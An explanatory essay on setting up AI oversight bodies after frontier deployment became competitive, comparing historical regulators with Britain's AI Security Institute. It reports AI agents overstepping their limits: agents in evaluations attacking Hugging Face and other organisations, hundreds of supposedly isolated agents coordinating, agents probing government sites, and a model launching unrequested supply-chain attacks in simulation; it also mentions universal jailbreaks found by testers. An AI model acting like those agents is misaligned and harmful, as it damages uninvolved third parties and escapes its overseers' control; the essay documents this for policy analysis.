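# Building AI governance institutions while frontier deployment is already competitive

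## Why building an overseer late is difficult

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train them. Since 2023, governments have tried to establish oversight of these models. The United Kingdom and the United States set up centres to test them, the European Union passed a law and opened an office to enforce it, China gave the work to an existing regulator, and New York and California passed state laws.

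The new oversight bodies all started after developers had begun selling AI products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the time these bodies had hired their first staff, several companies were competing for the same customers, engineers and investors. An overseer created at that point has to learn the technology largely from the companies it oversees, and any rule it makes helps or hurts existing businesses.

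### Testing bodies, standards bodies and regulators

The names of these organisations are a poor guide to their powers. A testing body evaluates models and advises government, but it cannot give a developer orders. It usually depends on developers voluntarily letting government staff try a model, often before release (pre-deployment testing), and a developer can narrow or withdraw that access. A standards body writes technical specifications, for instance on how to measure a model's ability to find flaws in software. Nobody has to follow a standard until a law, a contract or a large customer requires it. A regulator has statutory powers, granted by a legislature, to demand information, order changes or impose penalties without the company's consent.

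Suppose that a week before a launch, government evaluators find that a new model will help an amateur break into a hospital's network. If they work for a testing body, they can tell the developer and the minister, and perhaps publish their findings. The developer may well fix the problem for its own reasons, but if it would rather keep its launch date, the evaluators can do nothing more. A standards body could make the next such test more reliable, but it couldn't affect this launch. A regulator could demand the developer's test records and, if its statute allows, delay the release. Many statutes don't allow that, and regulators range from offices that collect reports to ones that must license a product before anyone can buy it.

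These institutional roles also overlap in practice. The American testing centre began inside a standards agency, and some laws assign the checking to an outside auditor, a private organisation that examines a developer's safety claims under a law, licence or contract.

### What "already competitive" meant

OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). By August 2026 it had passed $40 billion (The Business Times, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). Anthropic's may have been higher still, at more than $65 billion at the end of July, according to a single source cited by Reuters (2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Annualised figures overstate what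 a growing company earned over the past year, so the direction matters more here than the exact sums.

Since early 2024, new AI models have quickly overtaken the leading one. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped that index for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models then held the top place through June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of those later leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

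The British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, and European negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act that December. All three decisions fell within GPT-4's 352 days in the lead, the one long period when the leading model hardly changed. Whatever pace the founders expected, the leading model has since changed several times faster.

The count slightly overstates how often the lead changed. Epoch AI treats any increase in the score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, and it counts models, so a company that beats its own leading model also counts as a new leader. But the leader also had many competitors. A later Epoch AI table lists twelve new models from eight developers for July 2026 alone.

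### What older theories predict

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the problem of late oversight its best-known form in 1980, long before AI needed overseeing. He argued that a society can still steer a technology early in its life, but knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. Once the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted from his book in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The dilemma predicts that an overseer founded early will aim its rules at the wrong things, and that one founded late will know better what to do but find it too expensive.

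Much of Collingridge's argument concerns remedies for his dilemma, though people who cite him can give the impression that he thought governments were helpless. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation constantly invoke the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his argument. He wanted societies to make decisions they could correct later, which meant keeping several technical options open, favouring technology that tolerates error, managing how a technology becomes entrenched, and making experts less dogmatic. He also thought that many small units left a society freer than a few very large ones with specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure.

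Frontier AI looks bad by that last test, since a few companies run it from enormous data centres. Its reversibility depends on how a model is released. A developer can withdraw a model in an afternoon if it runs only on the developer's own computers, but cannot recall the weights, the numbers that make the model work, once it has published them. Frontier AI also presents both halves of the dilemma at once, because the industry is already entrenched while the newest model is only weeks old and nobody yet knows what it will do.

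A related difficulty is the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules and bodies that govern it. Gary Marchant's chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* attributes this gap both to the accelerating pace of technological development and to gridlocked legislatures, rigid regulations and slow courts. He expects some problems to fall under outdated frameworks and others to get no meaningful oversight.

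In his introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Andrew Askland explains that regulations often describe a technology as it is at one moment, and the technology then changes. His example is privacy law, whose drafters aimed at practices that had changed by the time the rules applied. He adds that officials cannot apply a principle well to facts they misunderstand. So a quicker legislature would solve only part of the problem, because government also needs staff who understand the technology.

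In Collingridge's account, an overseer that waits at least learns more about the technology. The pacing problem makes waiting less useful, because what the overseer learns may be about a model that customers have stopped using.

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, offered an account of motive, which the previous two ideas mostly leave out. He started with the state's power to coerce, which no company shares. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries try to get hold of this power, and that regulation of an industry is as a rule "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hurt substitutes or help complementary products, and fixed prices. Control over entry is often worth more to an industry than a subsidy, because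 a subsidy attracts newcomers who then take a share of it. He gave the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board was created in 1938.

Stigler's most careful example concerns trucks. In the early 1930s American railways were losing short-haul freight to them, and every state limited truck weights. Texas and Louisiana allowed a 14,000-pound payload on trucks that served only one railway station, and so did not compete with the railway, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more. Across states, Stigler found higher limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the average railway haul was long (so that trucks threatened the railways less), and where the roads were good. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel ones.

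That is evidence that economic interests shape rules. It is weaker evidence that one industry controls the regulator, since the farmers also gained something and much of the variation remains unexplained. People often call the steering of a regulator towards the interests of the industry it oversees "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase.

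Sam Peltzman, another economist, later offered a less absolute version of Stigler's theory. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) recounts his argument that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still protect large firms. Established companies can pay for drug approval more easily than small innovators can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business. If the same holds for AI, the largest developers would be able to afford required testing and newcomers would not, unless the law exempted them. This could happen without any corrupt officials. Even a testing body with no coercive power could be open to company influence, because its favorable assessment of a model has commercial value and the companies that want one also control access to the models.

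*The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2020, an electronic edition of a book some two decades older) offers a hopeful case. It examines why, between 1862 and 1928, the US Post Office and Department of Agriculture came to make policy with real independence from politicians while the Interior Department did not. Carpenter attributes the difference to reputation. Middle-level officials in the first two departments became known, among groups that had little else in common, for doing something useful that no one else did, which made them hard for politicians to ignore.

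According to Carpenter's theory, a body can earn independence that no statute gave it if it offers a unique service and wins several kinds of supporters. An AI testing body plausibly meets the first condition, because few organisations outside the companies can examine an unreleased model. The second is harder to meet because, unlike free rural mail delivery, which farmers could see at their own gates, pre-deployment testing takes place out of sight. The people who know whether the evaluators did it well are mostly ministers, other specialists and the developers themselves. The agencies Carpenter describes also took decades to build their reputations.

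### Two clocks

The EU AI Act shows how much more slowly regulation can move than AI development. The Act, whose provisions include duties on developers of general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks), entered into force on 1 August 2024. The powers to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026, about 104 weeks later. At a median of seven weeks at the top of the index, roughly fifteen models would lead it in that time.

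The true number was slightly lower than the estimate. In Epoch AI's later table, thirteen models took the lead between the two dates, and the lead changed companies six times. The estimate was too high because two leads lasted more than three months, which raised the average to about eight weeks.

How far the leading models advanced may matter more than how many held the lead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the top model when the Act entered into force, scores 130 on Epoch AI's index. Claude Fable 5, the top model when enforcement began, scores about 162, although an earlier edition of the index put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly ahead of it, and the difference is within the margin of error. In the roughly sixteen months between GPT-4's release and the Act's entry into force, the top score had risen by less than four points. The pace changed with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem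 at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them on 12 September 2024, six weeks after the Act entered into force.

A duty to report serious incidents still applies when a new model takes the lead, so this turnover does not prove that the law was obsolete before anyone could enforce it. However, a test report on the old model becomes nearly obsolete. The turnover therefore most affects bodies that mainly produce findings about particular models, and any part of a statute that describes the technology too exactly.

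### The agent incidents of summer 2026

From 11 to 13 July, about three weeks before the European powers began, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for public download. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, and published an account in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a cybersecurity evaluation, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations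 during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, September 2026). Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, September 2026).

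### Five questions for any overseer

A body's title and its founding speeches reveal little about what it could do in a summer like that one. Five questions get closer.

1. What may it compel? A power to demand documents differs from a power to stop a release, and some bodies have neither.
2. How does it get access to models? A statute can require access. A developer's permission lasts as long as the developer wishes, and may cover the finished product but not the version still in training.
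3. What money and staff does it have? Legal powers are of little use to an office without people who can read the evidence, and those people can also work for the developers.
4. Who can dismiss its head or stop it publishing? Independence means freedom from control by industry or by ministers, and a body may be well protected from one and exposed to the other.
5. Who supports it? If Carpenter is right, a body whose only friends are the minister who founded it and the companies that let it in will have trouble when either changes its mind.

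## Three earlier regulators: radio, nuclear power and fertility treatment

The oldest AI bodies have existed for about three years, too short a time to tell whether their founders chose well. Three regulators of older technologies have longer records. The United States set one up for radio in 1927, when hundreds of stations were already broadcasting. In 1954 it told its Atomic Energy Commission both to promote civilian nuclear power and to keep it safe. In Britain a voluntary body oversaw fertility clinics for six years before a statutory authority took over in 1991.

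### Radio: a temporary commission and a lasting industry

In the early 1920s the American Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, licensed radio stations under a 1912 law that gave him less power than he thought. According to museum.tv's encyclopedia entry *Federal Radio Commission*, one court held that he could not refuse a licence, and another that he could not punish a station for using a frequency he had not assigned to it. In July 1926 the Attorney General agreed with the courts, and federal control collapsed.

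The Federal Radio Commission (1927) first met on 15 March 1927 and had to fit 732 stations onto 89 wavelengths. About 250 stations had started up since the collapse, and others had raised their power or moved to frequencies they preferred. One commissioner complained that the interference could make a listener think he owned "a peanut roaster with assorted whistles".

The United States Radio Act of 1927 gave the new commission strong powers. It could decide who broadcast, on what frequency, at what power and during which hours, and it could compel documents and revoke licences. Breaking its rules could bring a fine of $500 for each offence, and breaking the Act itself a fine of up to $5,000 or up to five years in prison. Every applicant also had to sign away any claim to a frequency based on having used it before, which mattered because stations were already broadcasting when the commission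 was created. But the Act gave the commission no means of buying stations out, and it granted the licensing powers for only one year. After that, the Secretary of Commerce was to take over routine licensing, leaving the commission to settle disputes and appeals. Congress kept extending the commission's licensing powers and made them permanent in 1930.

Congress gave the commission very little money, so it had to draw on the Commerce Department's radio funds and work in the department's rooms. According to museum.tv, the commissioners did their own clerical work. A borrowed official spent several weeks reading 3,000 letters and telegrams from the public. By the end of November 1927, two of the five commissioners had died and a third had resigned. For several months the commission had only one member confirmed by the Senate.

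The Federal Radio Commission's second annual report (1928) listed $102,186 in funds for the year to June 1928. The commission had no legal division until 25 June 1928 and no engineering division until 1 August, more than sixteen months after its first meeting. Until then it relied on experts from the Bureau of Standards, the army and the navy. Its first general counsel, Louis Caldwell, had presented proposals to it on behalf of several stations only two months before he took the job, and he agreed to stay only for a limited time.

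The commission still had to act at once. In June 1927 it moved nearly every station to a new frequency, which helped in the big cities but left rural listeners with the whistling of two stations on one channel. It believed at least 400 stations would have to close before the interference stopped. In March 1928 Congress also required licences, channels, hours and power to be divided equally among five zones of the country. The commission then told 164 stations to prove that they served the public, and heard most of their cases in two weeks that July. It removed 62 stations, 36 of which had surrendered their licences or failed to defend them.

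General Order 40, issued on 30 August 1928, rearranged the rest. Forty of the 90 channels became "clear" channels, eight in each zone, each for a powerful station that could reach distant farms without interference. Thirty-five went to stations of up to 1,000 watts, normally with two or three on each channel, and fifteen went to other shared uses. About 600 stations therefore had to fit on 50 channels, and many had to share airtime with another station.

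Two young networks, NBC and CBS, gained the most. McChesney (1991), in *An Almost Incredible Absurdity for a Democracy*, reports that their share of stations rose from 6.4% in 1927 to 30% within four years. By 1931 they had nearly 70% of American broadcasting once hours and power are counted, and they owned or supplied all but three of the clear-channel stations. Non-profit stations, many of them at universities, lost the most. Licences ran for three months, after which anyone could challenge a station for its frequency. The commission usually split the hours and gave more of them to the better-equipped applicant. A university station that lost hours then found it harder to raise money for the equipment that might have won them back.

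The size of the loss is clearer than its timing. McChesney counts about 200 non-profit stations in 1927 and fewer than a third as many by 1933. MITH's *Origins of the NAEB and Educational Media* counts about 200 educational stations as late as 1934 and only 38 in 1935, though it notes that records differ. McChesney's dates imply that the commission's policies did most of the damage, whereas MITH's would shift much of the blame to the law that replaced the commission.

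McChesney blames the way the commission made its plan, writing that three commissioners with close ties to commercial broadcasting settled it in unpublicised sessions with broadcasters and engineers. His article is openly critical of commercial radio, and the commission's own account suggests a less one-sided process. The commission held a hearing in April 1928 that people from almost every interested group attended. The broadcasters' trade association asked for as little change as possible and the engineers wanted 50 clear channels, but neither got quite what it asked for. The commission denied favouring networks and pointed out that many stations had joined a network only after receiving a good assignment.

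Even if that defence is true, it may not help the university stations much. A rule that rewards good equipment and full schedules favours stations with money, which is closer to Peltzman's version of capture than to Stigler's.

The commission did try to restrain the networks. In September 1928 it ordered clear-channel stations less than 300 miles apart not to carry the same evening programme for more than an hour a day, with a few exceptions. Listeners protested. The commission postponed the order five times and repealed it on 20 December 1929, according to the orders reprinted in Radio Service Bulletin's *General Orders of the Federal Radio Commission* (1928). The public supported the commission for the sake of clear reception and popular programmes, so that support was of little use when the commission wanted to limit the companies providing both.

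The commission's formal independence was fairly good. The Act barred commissioners from holding a financial interest in radio and allowed no party more than three of the five seats. However, it set no grounds for dismissing commissioners, and the commission's mandate was so short that they had to go back to Congress to renew it. The Act also did not stop commissioners from joining the industry later. Henry Bellows, one of the original five, was the broadcasters' chief lobbyist by 1931.

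In 1934 Congress replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also took over telephone and telegraph regulation. That May, the Senate had voted 42 to 23 against an amendment to reserve a quarter of the channels for non-profit stations. The new law kept the old standard of "public interest, convenience or necessity" and re-enacted much of the 1927 Act (museum.tv, *Communications Act of 1934*). The FCC's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941) described NBC and CBS as dominant. In *The Modern Stentors*, Rosen (1980) judged that the industry's shape had never fundamentally changed since, though he also credited the system with reaching the widest possible audience.

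I think the lesson for anyone founding an institution in a hurry is that temporary arrangements can become permanent, because companies invest around them. According to figures from Jolliffe, the commission's chief engineer, about 130 stations disappeared between 1927 and the early 1930s, far fewer than the 400 the commission had thought necessary. Yet its division of channels into clear, regional and local lasted more than six decades.

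Radio was easier to regulate than AI in two ways, though. Anyone with a receiver could hear a station breaking the rules, so the commission did not need a company's permission to gather evidence. Interference also hurt broadcasters, so most of them wanted somebody to allocate the channels. AI developers lack this reason to want a regulator, because their models do not interfere with one another.

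### Nuclear power: promotion and safety under one roof

When civilian nuclear power began, the government had the expertise. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had run the American nuclear programme, including its weapons work, since 1947, and no private company had a power reactor to sell. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own reactors under licence and required the commission both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. Combining the two jobs was defensible at the time, since few people outside the commission's programme understood reactors well enough to do either.

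The trouble showed within two years, when a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied in 1956 to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, on Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. The commission's advisory committee on reactor safety concluded that nobody yet knew enough to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission issued a construction permit anyway, reasoning that research would settle the open questions before the reactor needed an operating licence. It also withheld the committee's report at first. Trade unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit. By then Congress had established the committee in law and required it to publish its reports on licence applications. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant at Fermi 1 and some of the fuel melted, without serious harm outside the plant.

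The commission took safety seriously in other ways. It required strong containment buildings, and in 1961 it moved its regulatory staff out from under the general manager who ran the promotional programmes. But the two sides still competed for money. Utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the late 1960s, many far larger than any then operating, and the licensing work grew much faster than the licensing staff. The regulators wanted to know whether emergency cooling water would reach the fuel if a main pipe broke, but the division that developed new reactors controlled the research budget. Its director, Milton Shaw, gave priority to the breeder, a design that makes more fuel than it uses.

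In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water failed to reach the model core. The commission adopted interim rules in 1971, and at the long public hearings that followed, scientists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules' assumptions. This probably hurt the commission more than any outside criticism, because the public could now see the best experts in the country disagreeing with their employer.

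The AEC had looked strong by the formal tests. It could refuse licences, shut down reactors and inspect plants, and it had its own laboratories. A president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Its weakness was that its supporters were mainly the industry and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the commission but also pressed it to get more reactors built. When environmental groups turned against nuclear power, the safety staff had few supporters of their own.

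The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. Licensing and safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975, and research and weapons went to a separate energy agency. Critics had argued for years that one body could not honestly do both jobs. The 1973 oil embargo added another reason for the split, because the government wanted an agency devoted to energy research and hoped that a separate regulator would license reactors faster. Congress might have waited longer if safety had been the only argument.

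The AEC's history suggests that a safety office needs its own research budget as well as formal separation. The proposal to keep Britain's AI testing body separate from a regulator reflects the same concern about mixed duties. Splitting an agency has limits, however. Most of the new commission's staff came from the AEC, and a presidential inquiry after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that the commission had kept some of the AEC's promotional outlook. Reactors take years to build and stay in one place, so regulators had time to debate a design before anyone depended on it.

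### Fertility treatment: from voluntary licences to law

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham in July 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Four years later the British government asked a committee of sixteen people to recommend rules. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired it, and its members included doctors, lawyers and a theologian.

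The Warnock committee could not agree on the moral status of an embryo, so its 1984 report concentrated on how the law should treat one. It recommended allowing research only during the first fourteen days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, the first visible sign of the future body's axis, appears at about that point. An inspector could check the limit by counting days, even if biologists disagreed about the streak's significance. Three members opposed all research on embryos, and the report included their dissent. The report also proposed a statutory licensing authority with a lay chair, so that doctors would not be the final judges of their own work.

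In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research, though the bill later ran out of parliamentary time. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists responded that year by creating and funding the Voluntary Licensing Authority. It had a lay chair, Mary Donaldson, and other lay members. It visited clinics, approved research projects and published guidelines, including a limit on how many embryos a doctor should transfer at once.

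The authority had weak formal powers. A clinic that ignored these guidelines could lose its approval but stay open, and inspectors needed a clinic's consent to enter. The professions it oversaw had founded it and could have stopped supporting it. The authority called itself a stopgap and kept asking for a law, and its published reports gave MPs several years of evidence that inspectors could oversee clinics effectively. Many clinics also wanted a statute, because the likely alternative was a ban.

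The government published its plans in 1987 with two versions of the central clause, one banning embryo research and one permitting it under licence. It left the choice to a free vote, in which MPs did not have to follow their party. Before the vote, scientists and patients' groups explained what the research was for. In April 1990, days before the Commons voted, a London team reported pregnancies after testing embryos for the risk of inherited disease. The Commons backed research by 364 votes to 193. It is hard to say how much the voluntary authority contributed to that reversal, since the campaign and the medical news came at the same time.

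When the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority took over in August 1991, creating an embryo outside the body without its licence became a crime, and keeping one past the fourteen-day limit could bring up to ten years in prison. Its inspectors could enter licensed premises and examine records. Clinics' fees and a government grant funded its work. The Act barred doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the Authority, but ministers appointed its members, so it was better protected from the profession than from the government. Its supporters included patients who wanted treatment and researchers who wanted a lawful way to work.

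Britain's experience suggests that a voluntary body can prepare the way for a regulator if people expect the law to follow and outsiders have a say in the meantime. But Britain had unusually favourable conditions. It started with only a few dozen clinics, whose doctors already answered to a professional body that could end their careers. The fourteen-day rule also restricted researchers very little for a long time, because until 2016 hardly anyone could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for nearly that long. AI evaluators have not had a limit that stayed so far ahead of the technology. Patients who disliked the British rules also had to travel to a foreign clinic, whereas customers can use a foreign AI model from home.

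## Britain's AI Security Institute: expertise first, no legal powers

Britain let a voluntary body gather experience with fertility clinics and then passed a law. It has so far taken only the first of these steps with frontier AI, through the AI Security Institute, a testing body inside government. The institute has money, well-known researchers and a record of examining models before release, but it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. In July 2025, ministers were asked in a parliamentary question whether they planned to give it statutory powers. Feryal Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

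### From taskforce to institute

In March 2023 the government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators. Viscount Camrose, then a technology minister, later conceded to a parliamentary committee that the paper's tone had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety. He said much of the government's effort since the white paper had gone into a new taskforce and a safety summit.

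The taskforce started that April with £100 million. Ministers modelled it on the team that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and in June they made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, its chair. He reported directly to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the Technology Secretary, and agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built large models. By September the body had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report that month, Hogarth wrote that the department had just one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived.

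He hired much as a start-up founder would, approaching researchers himself and offering them pay well above normal civil-service rates. The AI Security Institute still recruits on that basis, telling applicants on its website that it can "operate like a startup" within government and has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates its first evaluations to the same month. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release, according to Time magazine. The government was able to set up a working laboratory this quickly because it asked Parliament only for money.

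### What the new name changed

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out the practical changes in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute gained a team, shared with the Home Office, to work on criminal misuse, including AI-made images of child sexual abuse. It would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

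Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". That was roughly true of its largest programmes, which already dealt with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. Research on AI systems that escape human control also continued. Kyle listed it among the institute's subjects in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, and he wrote in a letter to Parliament that some risks might come from the models themselves, not only from people who misuse them. Some work on AI's social effects continued too, including a large study of how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science*.

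The speech presented the new name as a better description of the scientists' work. Politics probably also played a part. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and Britain wanted good relations with his government. Critics worried more about the institute's new partners than about its name. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was turning towards military and security uses of frontier AI, and warned that such systems have security flaws of their own. Kyle's department also used the announcement to publicise an agreement on economic growth with Anthropic, so the government was courting a company whose models its institute tested.

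### How a test of an unreleased model comes about

The institute's access began with a promise in June 2023, when Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. He named no models or deadlines. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-deployment testing.

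Access later became more routine. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, described "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers" in a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute and a developer first agree on general terms, sometimes in a memorandum of understanding, but most of the detailed terms are private.

Before a launch, the developer gives evaluators access to a version of the model, usually over the internet while it runs on the developer's machines, so the company keeps the weights. The version they need depends on what they are testing. Commercial models have safeguards. They are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and they often come with classifiers, separate programs that block harmful exchanges. To learn what the model could do for someone who had defeated these safeguards, evaluators need a version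 without them. Testing how hard the safeguards are to defeat requires the finished product, and evaluators work faster if the developer explains how it was built.

OpenAI supplied both kinds of access for ChatGPT Agent, which it released in July 2025. According to the safety report OpenAI published with the product (the "system card"), the institute's staff found seven "universal" attacks, each of which got past the safeguards on many different dangerous requests.

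The developer also decides how long the evaluators have, because it sets the launch date. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for work that had once taken months. A short test can still provide strong evidence of a dangerous capability, since the model only has to succeed once, but finding none is weak evidence of safety because the evaluators may have run out of time.

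During the test, the institute runs large sets of automated tasks, using software it also gives to other researchers for free, and specialists attack the safeguards by hand. The developer gets the results first. In autumn 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the company their findings before the release, and published a joint report about a month after the release. Telling the developer first is sensible when a report describes a flaw that criminals could use. It also gives the developer a chance to argue about the wording, and outsiders cannot tell how often that happens.

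In May 2024 the institute published results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple, so readers could not tell whose safeguards had failed. Later reports named the models tested. None of the reports certifies that a model is safe, and the institute said at its founding that it would not do so.

In a recent evaluation, the institute tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, before OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September 2026. The evaluators measured how often the model, working as an agent, would attack targets outside its assigned task. They ran the tests in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on such targets without being asked, meaning an attack that reaches a victim through software or suppliers it trusts. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did the same in 6.3% of runs, as The Next Web reported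 in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

These percentages do not predict how a customer's agent will behave, since the public version of Astra has the classifiers and refuses advanced cyber requests. The gap between the two models is more worrying, because one might have expected a more capable model to follow its instructions better. The institute reported the result on 28 September, so OpenAI's customers could not act on it until 25 days after the release began, although OpenAI could act sooner.

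### Unsanctioned actions in the institute's own tests

In July 2026, agents in the institute's own test runs took unapproved actions on the live internet. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* mentions a post in which the institute described "unsanctioned agent behaviour" with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute published the post after Anthropic disclosed breaches in its own evaluations.

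Evaluators learn little about how an agent would behave in real use if they test it without tools or freedom, and they often have to remove safeguards on purpose to test for dangerous abilities. But if the agent also has an open internet connection, a test that goes badly can harm someone who never agreed to take part. A testing body therefore needs the same precautions it would urge on a developer. It should use a closed network wherever a simulation will do, limit the agent's permissions, have someone watch the run who can stop it, and plan how to warn outsiders. The institute published an account, but no AI law required it to, so the public was relying on the institute's good faith, much as it relies on a developer's.

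### Money and a new ministry

The first £100 million was start-up funding. In November 2023 the government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided the need remained. By 2025 the institute was telling job applicants that it had £66 million a year. On 24 October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, nearly two years of funding at that rate, along with £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats.

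It helped that, two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The institute's share was about a quarter of the £500 million that the wider Budget put into testing frontier AI and into cyber defence, including protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

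The institute had changed ministries by then. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and divided DSIT's work among other departments. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet to lead AI strategy and promote growth. It is separate from the 2023 taskforce, despite the similar name.

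### September 2026: models the institute did not get

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The same month, the United States temporarily blocked foreign users from the latest versions of both.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without letting the institute test it first, which it had never done before. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that the company had declined to submit the model. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. De Zoete gave a Commons committee a narrower account, saying that Anthropic had said no organisation outside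 the United States had access.

Three weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. Both companies launched the models on 22 September. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet the institute had tested Astra before its release that month, so either the policy had exceptions or American testers had finished testing Astra first.

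That day in New York, Burnham told an audience that his institute worked closely with the United States and the leading laboratories, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). British officials played down the damage, and Washington had asked only to test first. But if American testing lasts until launch day, Britain can no longer test models before deployment.

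Some critics think Britain should require AI developers to cooperate instead of asking them to. Stuart Harvey, who runs Datactic, argued in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the government should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. That would deal with a reluctant developer, but it would help less if the reluctance came from the White House, because a company caught between two governments might release its models later in Britain, or not at all.

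### The directors' letter of 29 November

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, sent on 29 November 2026, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that developers were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". No 10 posted a copy of the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026).

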